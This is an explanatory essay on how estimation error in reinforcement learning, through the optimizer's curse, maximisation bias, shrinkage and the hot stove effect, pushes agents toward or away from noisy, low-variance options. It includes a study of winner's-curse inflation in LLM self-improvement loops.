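# How estimation error pushes learned agents toward predictable, low-variance environments

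## Value estimates, noise and predictable states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent might play a video game, steer a robot or pick the next advertisement on a web page. It can't observe the true value of its options, so it estimates them from a limited and partly random history, and the estimates contain errors. Some errors make options look too good and others make them look too bad, but they may not cancel out. An agent that acts on these estimates might drift toward quiet, predictable situations even though nobody designed it to prefer them. Some mechanisms push it that way and others push it the opposite way, and distinguishing them requires being precise about what is noisy, uncertain or predictable.

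### How an agent learns what its options are worth

At each step the agent finds itself in a state s (a position on a board, say, or a camera image). It takes an action a, receives a number r, the reward, and lands in a new state s′. Its aim is a high return, which is the total reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 today if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The true value of an action is the average return that follows from it. The value estimate Q(s, a) is the agent's current guess at that average, and the estimation error is the difference between the two.

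The best-known rule for improving the guess is Q-learning. After every step the agent makes this replacement:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first part of the bracket, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the target. It is the reward r the agent just received plus the highest value estimate for any action a′ in the new state s′, discounted by γ. The agent subtracts its old estimate from the target, then moves the estimate by a fraction α of the difference, where the step size α is between 0 and 1.

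Murphy applies the rule to a three-cell corridor with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, using γ = 0.9, α = 1 and initial estimates of zero. The first successful trip sets the estimate for the last step to 1. The second raises the estimate for the step before it to 0.9, and the third raises the one before that to 0.81. The rule updates each estimate using the next one, so both value and errors spread backward through the corridor. If chance had set the last estimate to 1.5, the earlier ones would have become 1.35 and 1.215. The "max" is another source of error, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually an overestimate (the optimizer's curse).

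Q-learning provably reaches the right values if the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and shrinks the step size α at a suitable rate. Real agents have finite time and mostly take the action that already looks best. To keep learning about the other actions, they must explore by sometimes taking one of them. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value.

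A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is a learning problem in which the state never changes. The agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options without knowing how their rewards are distributed, and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Its choice does not affect which options it has later, so the update simplifies to Q ← Q + α(r − Q). Bandits are the easiest place to look for a bias because no estimate is calculated from another.

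### Three quantities that come apart

Outcome variance is how widely the rewards that follow an action spread around their mean. Learning does not remove it, but can remove estimation error, which depends on what the agent has experienced so far. A state is predictable if the agent's model can accurately forecast the observations, rather than the rewards, that come next.

The predictability of an agent's observations, the variance of its outcomes and the error in its value estimates are separate quantities. If someone tosses a fair coin in front of the agent and no reward depends on the result, the next observation is as unpredictable as a two-way event can be, but the outcome variance is zero. If the agent is instead in a bare room with a lottery machine that pays 100 or nothing, and the room looks the same after every play, it can predict its next view perfectly even though its rewards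 vary widely. After a million plays, it also knows the mean payout almost exactly, so its estimation error is small despite the high variance. An agent that has never opened a door with a fixed payment of 5 behind it may be off by 5, even though the payment involves no randomness.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tests agents on a 30-by-30 grid in which every cell displays 200 black-or-white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same pattern, and in the other half the pattern is random on every visit. Movement is fully reliable. The experiment compared ways of rewarding exploration. The agent rewarded for bad predictions moved into the random half and stayed there. Its final prediction error on the learnable cells was 7.11, against 2.35 for an agent that wandered aimlessly. This failure is called the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows static.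 *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes it to a confusion between randomness in the world and gaps in the agent's knowledge. The same confusion could also drive an agent away from noise if its designer penalized bad predictions instead of rewarding them.

Researchers call uncertainty "aleatoric" when it comes from chance and "epistemic" when it comes from lack of knowledge. Many papers treat epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which the usual measure labels all of the uncertainty epistemic although no amount of training data reduces it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for too many distinct quantities, including a model's own uncertainty, its accuracy and the spread of the data. The claim that an agent "avoids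 uncertainty" is therefore too vague to test, because the agent could be avoiding spread in its rewards, options it knows little about, or noisy observations.

### How variance feeds error

The three quantities are distinct but not independent. Take n independent rewards with standard deviation σ and average them. Variances of independent draws add up, so the sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The error of the average therefore has standard deviation

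σ/√n

Sampling noise is the part of estimation error that arises because the agent has seen a limited number of random outcomes. If an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, its payoff has a standard deviation of 1, and the typical error in the agent's estimate of its average payoff is 0.5 after 4 tries, 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000. If an option always pays the same amount, the standard deviation is 0 and one try is enough. With equal experience of both, the agent's estimate is therefore typically more accurate for the option whose payoff varies less.

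The formula holds only if n does not depend on the results and the estimate is a plain average, and learning agents often break these conditions. An agent that gives up on an option after a few bad draws stops collecting the data that would correct its estimate (the hot stove effect). A plain average also requires a step size of 1/n. If the step size α is fixed instead, recent rewards always count for more than old ones, and the error levels off at σ√(α/(2 − α)) rather than vanishing. With α = 0.1 that is about 0.23σ, so the estimate for a noisy option keeps fluctuating however long the agent practises.

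Prediction has a floor of a similar kind. If a model forecasts a number and squared error measures its loss, then

expected loss = (forecast − true mean)² + variance of the data

and learning can shrink only the first term. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives the general version, in which expected loss is the excess loss from an imperfect forecast plus the dispersion of the data. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid the best forecast for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. Over 200 pixels that makes a distance of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07, and no amount of training gets a model below it.

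Predictable environments are also quicker to learn. *EUBRL* (2025) analyses a standard Bayesian model that counts which states have followed which actions, and proves that its uncertainty after n visits lies between the order of 1/n² and the order of 1/n. Putting the extreme cases into the formula gives a rate of 1/n² where the same state always follows and 1/n where several states follow at random. After equal experience, an agent that chooses actions based on its confidence in its model would therefore be more confident in predictable states.

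Unpredictable events can also raise outcome variance, but only when their possible outcomes differ in value. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists three sources of randomness: the rewards, the transitions between states, and the agent's own choice of actions. Suppose the reward is fixed and an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. If those states are worth 10 and 0, then with γ = 0.9 the Q-learning target has a standard deviation of 4.5. If both are worth 5, the standard deviation is zero, however different the two states look. In most practical tasks, unpredictable events probably do lead to states of different value, so unpredictability and outcome variance will tend to rise together. Experimenters need to vary the two independently to determine which one an agent avoids.

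### How an error spreads to similar states

A separate entry for every state works in a corridor of three cells and is hopeless for camera images, where no exact state ever comes up twice. The usual remedy is function approximation: the agent stores its value estimates in a model with shared parameters, such as a neural network. Adjusting the parameters to correct the estimate at one state then moves the estimates at other states too. For a small step on state x, the change at another state y is roughly

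change at y ≈ α × (error at x) × K(x, y)

where K(x, y) is the inner product of the gradients at the two states, a measure of how far both estimates depend on the same parameters in the same way. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call this inner product interference. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, show that in infinitely wide networks K stays constant throughout training. The estimate at any input then moves at a rate that depends on the errors at the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to that input. Their result covers deterministic environments with targets that stay frozen between updates, so it is an idealisation, but it shows the mechanism plainly.

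If K is scaled so that a state's similarity to itself is 1, and α = 0.1, a lucky payoff of +1 in one state raises that state's estimate from 0 to 0.1. It also raises the estimate for a second state, whose similarity to the first is 0.8, from 0 to 0.08, although the agent has never been there. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same effect in ordinary training, where each update on a small batch of experiences also changes the network's outputs for states outside the batch.

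With this sharing, improving one state's estimate can spoil others, but it can also speed up learning about similar states, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Noise from a lottery can distort the estimates for calm states that resemble it, while experience of calm states can steady the estimate for the lottery. The distortion may also be smaller than the formula suggests. Bengio and colleagues found that temporal-difference learning, the family to which Q-learning belongs, easily settles into low interference, where updating one state's estimate has little effect on others. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents trained this way update their estimates almost as a lookup table would. In networks that learn a policy directly, each update affects other states much more.

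### A test with two options

A small bandit problem can test whether learning pushes an agent toward predictable options. The safe option always gives a reward of 0, and the risky option gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so the agent gains nothing on average by preferring either, and any preference must come from how it learns. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) open *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* with this choice. They call a learner risk-neutral if, in the long run, it picks options of equal mean equally often, and they prove that ε-greedy is not always risk-neutral.

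An agent is biased toward predictability if it chooses the lower-variance or more predictable of two options more than half the time when their true mean rewards are equal. This share has to be measured across many independent runs, because an agent that settles on the safe option in half of its runs and the risky one in the other half looks biased in every run but has no bias overall. With 1,000 runs, the share of safe choices in a given round has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a share of 55% would be hard to attribute to chance.

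The basic version does not distinguish a dislike of variable rewards from a dislike of unpredictable observations. To separate them, an experimenter can have one option lead to a screen of static and the other to a blank screen, and swap the screens between runs. The static should affect the choices of an agent whose objective includes its own prediction error, but not those of an agent that learns only from rewards and keeps a separate entry for each option.

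Because the two options have equal means, a difference in average reward can't explain a preference for the safe one. That preference would lower the agent's reward if the risky option had the higher mean. For example, if the risky option gave +1.2 instead of +1, its mean would be 0.1, and the agent would lose an average of 0.1 each time it chose the safe option.

Some agents avoid variable rewards because their designers asked for caution, not because of estimation error. A common method is to score each option by its mean reward minus λ times its variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the risky option scores −0.1 and the safe one 0, so even an agent with perfect knowledge picks the safe option. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) trains agents with a variance penalty in a world that contains a puddle of highly variable rewards. The penalised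 agents go around the puddle, while the ordinary agent walks through it, and the penalty cuts the variance of returns by 40 to 50% at a comparable average return. In a bandit experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026), the risk-averse learner had a slightly lower average than the risk-neutral one (12.96 against 13.01) and a slightly lower standard deviation (2.34 against 2.41).

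Caution can also be correct without any penalty. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that must stay solvent to keep playing, and assumes that they optimise perfectly. If one loss would put an agent out of the game, the agent also loses the rewards from later rounds, so the two options no longer have equal value. If λ is zero, a loss doesn't end the game and the true means are equal, the bias that remains comes from estimation error.

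## Why picking the highest estimate favours noisy options

An agent with a value estimate for every option can try to maximise its reward by choosing the option with the highest estimate. When some estimates are noisier than others, this rule favours the options with noisier estimates, which is the opposite of a bias toward predictability. This happens even if every estimate is right on average.

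### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered someone choosing among n options using only an estimate V(i) of each true value μ(i). The estimates are unbiased, meaning that each V(i) would average out at μ(i) if the person repeated the study many times. On average, an option picked at random is worth as much as its estimate, but the option with the highest estimate is worth less, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest when its error is upward.

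Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves this in one line. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, since V(b) is unbiased and the identity of b doesn't depend on the estimates. So the left-hand side, the disappointment, averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equal in size.

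In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is expected to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations. This expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a figure of about 2 for thirty options from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. The disappointment grows because each extra option is another chance for an extreme error, though each adds less than the one before.

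Overestimation is worst when the options have equal true values. If one option is clearly better than the rest, the agent will usually pick it for that reason, and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but their simulation contained a mistake. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 at Δ = 1, and from 0.05 to 0.21 at Δ = 2. Expected disappointment therefore falls much more slowly as Δ grows than the original paper suggested. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still contain the old figures. At Δ = 1 the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, so an agent that usually chooses correctly can still be badly overoptimistic.

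The effect is weaker when options share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the chooser picks an overestimated option. If the two errors always match, the chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero. In agents that use function approximation, similar options tend to share errors, so the curse should come mainly from choices between options that the network treats as different.

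### Unequal noise

So far every estimate has been equally noisy, and the curse has made the agent too optimistic without favouring any kind of option. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, pointed out that the problem gets worse if an agent compares ten plans that it can estimate with low noise and ten that it can estimate only with high noise. He gave no numbers, so suppose that all twenty true values are 0 and that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first group and 1 in the second. The highest of the ten low-noise estimates averages about 0.15. For a low-noise option to win, all ten noisy estimates must fall below roughly that level. Each does so with a probability of about 0.56, so the probability that all ten do is about 0.56^10, or 0.003. A noisy option therefore wins about 99.7% of the time, and the agent expects it to be worth around 1.54 when its true value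 is 0.

The preference for noisy options disappears when there are only two options. If two independent estimates have the same mean and symmetric errors, each is equally likely to be higher, however noisy one of them is. The agent therefore picks the noisy option half the time, and a two-option test for a bias toward predictability would show nothing. The noisy option still causes all the overoptimism. If its error has a standard deviation of 1 and the other estimate is exact, its estimate averages 0.80 above its true value when the agent picks it. The choices themselves shift only when there are more options. With one exactly known option and nine noisy ones, all worth 0, the agent picks the known one only if all nine errors are negative. That happens once in 512 tries, whereas a random pick would choose it once in ten. An experiment that looks for this effect therefore needs more than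 two options.

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which favouring noisy options leads to a worse choice. Ten boxes of gold coins are labelled with estimates of their contents. One box contains 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the reader's draw, those labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so five of the nine worse boxes looked better than the best one. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label, 60, gets 45 coins instead of 50.

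In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a more realistic case in which true values vary within each group. The options are 30 charitable projects whose true effects have a mean of 0 lives saved and a standard deviation of 100. The estimation error has a standard deviation of 50 for 15 of the projects and 200 for the other 15. Over ten thousand runs, the project with the highest estimate came from the noisy group 93% of the time. Picking whichever group's front-runner had the higher estimate was wrong about 70% of the time. Ignoring the noisy group would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

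"Noisy" here means a large estimation error, whatever its source. The rule favours variable outcomes only through the σ/√n error that they leave behind, and it equally favours an option with constant rewards if the agent's guess about it is poor. (The noisy-TV problem is a separate effect, since it comes from the agent's reward and not from errors in its value estimates.)

### The maximum inside Q-learning

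A Q-learning agent picks the highest estimate twice, once to choose its action and once in the "max" of its target. The second use makes the value estimates themselves too optimistic. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this problem in 1993, and it is now called maximisation bias.

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning gives an example with two states. The agent starts in state A, where going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to state B, where each of many actions ends the episode with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and variance 1. Going left therefore loses 0.1 on average, so the agent should always go right. Yet a Q-learner at first goes left much more often than right. With ε = 0.1, random exploration alone would take it left 5% of the time, but even after long training it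 goes left about 10% of the time.

Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each of them once. The highest of the ten estimates then averages −0.1 + 1.54 = 1.44, which makes B look much better than the exit. After k tries of each action the average is −0.1 + 1.54/√k, which doesn't fall to zero until k is about 237. B therefore looks better than the exit until the agent has made about 2,370 visits, spread evenly across the actions. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the errors level off at about 0.23, and the highest estimate would stay near +0.25 for as long as the agent kept sampling the ten actions evenly. Real learners instead return to whichever action looks best, and the new rewards pull an inflated estimate down, so B stops looking better than the exit sooner than these figures suggest.

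In the example, the agent is drawn to a noisy state, B, over a quiet one that is better. This happens because B has both noisy rewards and many actions. If its rewards were always −0.1, the agent would know B was worse after trying each action once. If B had only one action, the agent would not be taking the maximum of several estimates, so noise would not inflate B's value on average.

In longer tasks the overestimates build up. A backup in Q-learning takes a maximum over actions and, over many updates, averages across the states that might come next. This averaging doesn't cancel the errors. Gelman (2026) explains why in *The optimizer's curse*, using a decision tree in which chance decides the situation and the decision maker then picks the better-looking of two options. Each situation contributes an overestimate, so the average is also an overestimate. If every maximum adds an overestimate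 of b, the target for an early state is too high by γb + γ²b + γ³b + …, which sums to γb/(1 − γ), or 9b when γ = 0.9.

Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy in 2010, called double Q-learning. The agent keeps two sets of estimates and learns them from separate experiences. One set picks the best-looking action in the next state, and the other supplies the value of that action. A lucky error in the first set can still decide which action the agent picks, but it no longer raises the target, and in Sutton and Barto's example the attraction of B all but disappears. (A later variant, clipped double Q-learning, takes the lower of two estimates and can overshoot in the cautious direction.)

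### Planning with a learned model

Some agents learn a model of how the world responds, use it to simulate many possible plans and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Each prediction is the plan's true value plus the model's error, so the best prediction is often partly the result of a large favourable error. With 1,000 plans of equal value and independent, normally distributed errors of equal spread, the best prediction would exceed the true value by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. Many plans share steps and therefore errors, which reduces this excess. But the model's errors are usually largest where it has seen little data, so a search that includes plans in those regions can find larger overestimates.

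Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, measured how large this effect can be by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities with limited places. In the simulation, an algorithm learns a model of who finds work where, then looks for the assignment with the highest predicted employment. The model predicted gains of around 60%, even though the simulation was built so that no assignment could do better than a random one. Published studies that used the same kind of evaluation on real refugee data had reported gains of 22 to 75%. One of the research teams has since established gains with a method that needs no model, but the original figures were not enough to tell a large gain from none.

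Bastani and colleagues looked at 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and all but two evaluated the decisions with a predictive model. A frequent defence is to split the data and train one model for choosing and another for evaluating, much as double Q-learning does. This works against sampling noise, because the two models then make independent random errors. It fails if both models are wrong in the same way, for example because both assume a straight-line relationship where the real one is curved, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. The mechanism is the same in reinforcement learning, but the 60% figure doesn't measure the size of the effect there, because the refugee problem involves one round of decisions, while an agent in a game or a robot plans many steps ahead.

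### How shrinkage reverses the preference

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior expectation, a procedure called shrinkage. Suppose that true values across options follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and that an estimate V has error variance σ². The posterior mean, the best guess after seeing V, is

m + α(V − m), with α = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

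In titotal's simulation, τ is 100 and m is 0. A well-measured project with σ = 50 has α = 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. A badly measured project with σ = 200 has α = 0.2, so the same estimate shrinks to 50. After this adjustment, the top project was as likely to beat its estimate as to fall short of it.

The adjustment also changes which option wins. Raw estimates differ from one another because true values differ and because errors do, so their standard deviation across options is √(τ² + σ²), which grows with the noise. Multiplying by α gives the standard deviation of the posterior means:

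τ²/√(τ² + σ²)

This shrinks as the noise grows. A badly measured option stays close to the prior mean whatever its data look like, so it rarely comes out on top. With τ = 1 the numbers are:

| Error sd σ | Spread of raw estimates | Weight α | Spread of posterior means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 0.50 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 3.162 | 0.10 | 0.316 |

Among ten options from the first row and ten from the second, a noisy option has the highest raw estimate about 73% of the time, and a well-measured option has the highest posterior mean exactly as often. The frequencies match because shrinkage inverts the ratio between the two groups' spreads. In titotal's simulation, where the ratio is 2, the noisy group had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time, and the well-measured group had the highest posterior mean 90% of the time.

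Statisticians found this reversal in maps. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, studied how to highlight the tenth of counties with the most radon, a radioactive gas, in their homes. Their data covered 274 counties, with between 1 and 261 homes measured in each. Their formulas assume that true radon levels are unrelated to the number of homes measured, and give a county with one measured home a 20% chance of being highlighted on a map of raw averages, against 7% for a county with a hundred. On a map of posterior means, the chances are 2% and 13%. They also found that drawing one random value from each county's posterior distribution and highlighting the highest draws favours neither kind of county. An agent that picks its actions this way is using Thompson sampling.

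Shrinkage produces a bias toward predictability in the strict sense, between options with equal true means, only when those means lie above the prior mean. Suppose the prior mean is 0, τ is 1, and an agent compares an option with σ = 0.1 to one with σ = 1. If both are truly worth 1, the agent pulls the noisy estimate down much further and picks the well-measured option about 83% of the time. If both are worth −1, it pulls the noisy estimate up much further and picks the noisy option equally often. If both are worth 0, it has no preference. An agent searching for the best of many options mostly compares options that are better than average, so in practice the preference for well-measured ones should dominate.

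Well-measured options can still be noisy, though. For example, an agent that uses shrinkage might have played a lottery 10,000 times (outcome sd 10, estimation error 0.1) and tried a far steadier option once (outcome sd 0.5, estimation error 0.5). If both look good, it will tend to prefer the lottery. Such an agent leans toward quiet options only if it has tried all the options about equally often, or has tried the quiet ones more.

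This preference is justified when the prior is right. In titotal's simulation, the adjustment raised the share of correct choices between the two groups' front-runners from about 30% to 75%, and the adjusted rule saved more lives than any of the alternatives. But a real agent doesn't know τ or σ. It has only estimates, which mix true differences with errors.

A bad prior can even bring the overoptimism back. Machine-learning models use a crude form of shrinkage called regularisation, which pulls predictions toward zero where data are scarce. Suppose a rarely tried action has a true value of −10, but the model shrinks its prediction to −2. The model correctly predicts −3 for a familiar action. An optimiser picks the first action and gets −10 instead of −3. A second model trained on fresh data would also predict about −2, so it would not reveal the error. Bastani and colleagues prove that errors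 of this kind can produce arbitrarily large false gains, even when the model is accurate on its historical data and flexible enough to represent the truth.

### When a very high estimate is a bad sign

Shrinkage requires the agent to know which estimates are noisy. If it doesn't, options with higher estimates can be worse on average than options with lower ones. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made this argument about top performers in 2012. When some people's results depend on luck much more than others', the most extreme results come mainly from the people who depend more on luck.

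In an example using the first and last rows of the table, half of the options have σ = 0.1 and half have σ = 3, the prior mean is 0, and the agent can't tell which are which. An estimate of 2 could plausibly come from either group, and the expected true value is about 0.82. An estimate of 4 nearly always belongs to a noisy option, because raw estimates of well-measured options have a standard deviation of only about 1, which makes a 4 almost impossible. The expected true value is then only 0.41. An agent that takes the highest estimate is therefore overoptimistic and also does worse than if it had taken a moderately high one.

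Selection can also favour luck over skill when all options are equally noisy, if the noise occasionally produces enormous values. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill and a fixed amount of luck, and replaced the worst-performing tenth in every period. When luck was normally distributed, the share of skilled firms kept rising. With a long-tailed distribution, the share rose at first and then fell back toward 50%, because the longest-surviving firms had results so extreme that skill made little difference.

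That decline occurred only because each firm kept the same luck for life. When Denrell and colleagues redrew luck every period, selection kept favouring skill under both distributions. A learning agent can therefore detect a lucky estimate by collecting new data about the option it currently favours, but not by repeating comparisons on the same old data, which leaves the estimate unchanged.

### Language models that select their own improvements

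In some recent systems, a large language model repeatedly revises its own instructions, scores each new version on the same small set of test questions, and keeps it if the score goes up. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this with small Qwen models on three tasks: classifying questions, classifying messages from bank customers, and solving grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items. Hu and Tang then tested the surviving instruction on 600 other items the loop had not used.

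With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score on the selection set was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the other 600 items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This was the clearest result from Hu and Tang, who had fixed their hypotheses and design before the runs started.

Their formula for a single round is the optimizer's curse with shrinkage built in. The best of K candidates looks better than it is by an average of

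(1 − h) × κ × √(s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of the candidates' true effects, e is the noise specific to each candidate, and h = s²/(s² + e²) is the shrinkage weight. The factor κ is the average maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four candidates, as in Smith and Winkler's table. If s is 7 points and e is 6 points with 16 items, the overstatement is about 4 points. With 256 items, e falls to 1.5 points and the overstatement to 0.3 points. The loop also rejects candidates that don't look like improvements, which selects further for luck. It repeats this process for up to 20 rounds.

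The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction was often a real improvement, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on what they would replace. This left many bad candidates that could be selected because of a misleadingly high score. When Hu and Tang started a newer model from an already competent instruction, measured accuracy in loops with 16 items rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two classification tasks. On the 600 other items, accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

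A more careful acceptance rule shrinks each measured gain toward a prior from pilot runs and accepts the change only if the result is positive. This rule improved isolated decisions on fresh items, but whole runs using it ended 2.1 points below those using the simple rule, a difference that could be due to chance. Testing the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the loop's reported progress and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

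Hu and Tang also describe a possible side effect, which they call lock-in. After the loop selects a lucky instruction, every later candidate must beat its inflated score. If the current instruction scores 10 points too high on the selection set and a challenger's score is accurate, the challenger must be more than 10 points better to replace it, so the loop would reject smaller but real improvements. Some of the data fit this. With 16 items, when the loop replaced an instruction that it had itself selected, it overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, while the formula for a fresh selection set predicts 9.7. Lock-in would reduce the overstatement in this way because the old instruction's score was already inflated. But the experiment didn't isolate the cause, and in the one setting where Hu and Tang drew a new selection set every round, the final gain was no larger.

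The study doesn't test whether such loops tend to select instructions with more variable results, because the scoring rules and the models' answers were close to deterministic. When an agent acts in the world, the same instruction can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Hu and Tang's formula predicts a larger overstatement for such agents, to the extent that the extra noise differs between candidates.

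## Why learners abandon variable options after bad luck

If an agent's choices don't affect its data, picking the higher of two estimates doesn't favour the noisier option. But a learning agent usually sees the reward only of the option it picks, so early luck determines how much it later learns about each option and which of its errors it corrects. This pushes agents away from variable options, even when there are only two options.

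### The hot stove effect

Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the effect's name to Mark Twain, who observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on any stove, hot or cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the idea to explain why people and organisations look risk averse. An agent that repeats what worked keeps testing the options it overrates, and the new results bring those estimates down, but it stops testing the options it underrates, so those estimates stay too low.

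The effect is easiest to see in the earlier two-option test, where the safe option gives 0 and the risky one gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the agent never explores and starts by trying the risky option once. Half the time it gets −1, so it switches to the safe option and never finds out that it was unlucky. If it gets +1, it keeps choosing the risky option until its losses outnumber its wins, then quits for good. With even odds, this is certain to happen eventually. About 75% of such agents quit within 10 tries, and 92% within 100.

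Denrell and March found that the bias affects new options as well as risky ones. They also found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens it, because the agent then sometimes returns to options that have given poor results. However, the agent also persists longer with options that really are bad.

### The size of the bias

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the bias appears even if the agent only samples an option less after a bad start, without abandoning it. For example, a firm disappointed by graduates of one university may still hire a few of them when its preferred candidates turn it down, so it keeps learning about that university's graduates, but slowly.

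In his model, the payoffs of an option are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The learner first takes k samples. If their average is above a cutoff c, it takes h more, and otherwise it takes l more. It then averages everything it has seen. The mean of this final estimate is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k/2σ²)

If a learner takes two samples, then ten more after a good start or one more after a bad start, and the cutoff is 0, the exponential term equals 1. The remaining factor is −σ × 12.73/90.24, or −0.141σ. The estimate averages −0.141 when σ = 1 and −0.705 when σ = 5, although the true value is 0 in both cases.

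Good and bad starts are equally common and equally large, but later samples dilute the good ones much more. If the first two samples average +1, ten more follow and add 0 on average, so the expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more sample follows, and the expected final estimate is −2/3.

The bias is proportional to σ, so the learner's pessimism becomes a preference for low-variance options. An option with no variance has no bias. If the learner compares its final estimate with a riskless option worth 0, it picks the riskless one about 58.5% of the time. This share is the same for every positive σ, because changing σ multiplies all payoffs by a positive constant, which doesn't change their signs.

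Denrell proves that the direction of the bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on a two-step rule. If n is the number of later samples, then for any payoff distribution with a mean

bias = Cov(first average, k/(k + n))

where k/(k + n) is the weight of the first samples in the final average. A learner that takes more samples after a better start gives good starts less weight, so the covariance is negative. A learner that took more samples after a worse start would end up too optimistic. The bias fades as the samples accumulate, but an agent that has been disappointed accumulates them slowly. A similar result holds when recent payoffs count for more than old ones, as they do with a constant step size.

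### Both biases at once

Estimates can be too low on average even though the optimizer's curse makes the chosen option's estimate too high, because the two biases have different causes. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) separates them. Sampling an option more when it looks good biases its estimate downward, while stopping when the results look good, or reporting only the best-looking option, biases it upward. When all three practices occur together, the net bias can have either sign. These results assume only that the payoff distributions have means.

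Denrell's example shows both errors. At σ = 1, the final estimate averages −0.141 across all learners. It averages about +0.25 among the 41.5% whose estimate ends up above 0 and who would therefore choose the variable option over a riskless 0. So an agent can be too optimistic about the options it is using and too pessimistic about those it has neglected. Anyone who checks only the options in use would miss the pessimism.

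### Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner shrinks its estimate toward the prior mean, and shrinks it less as samples accumulate. Denrell shows that this removes the bias on average. A rational learner can't expect its belief to move in a known direction, because it would already have adjusted the belief. The average belief across learners therefore stays at the prior mean, whatever the sampling rule.

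Most learners still end up below that mean. Denrell simulated Bayesian learners whose options had true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so half of the options were worth less than 0. Under the same rule as before, each learner took two samples and then either ten more or one more. When the payoffs had a variance of 1, 53.4% of the learners ended with a negative belief, and 57.7% did when the variance was 5.

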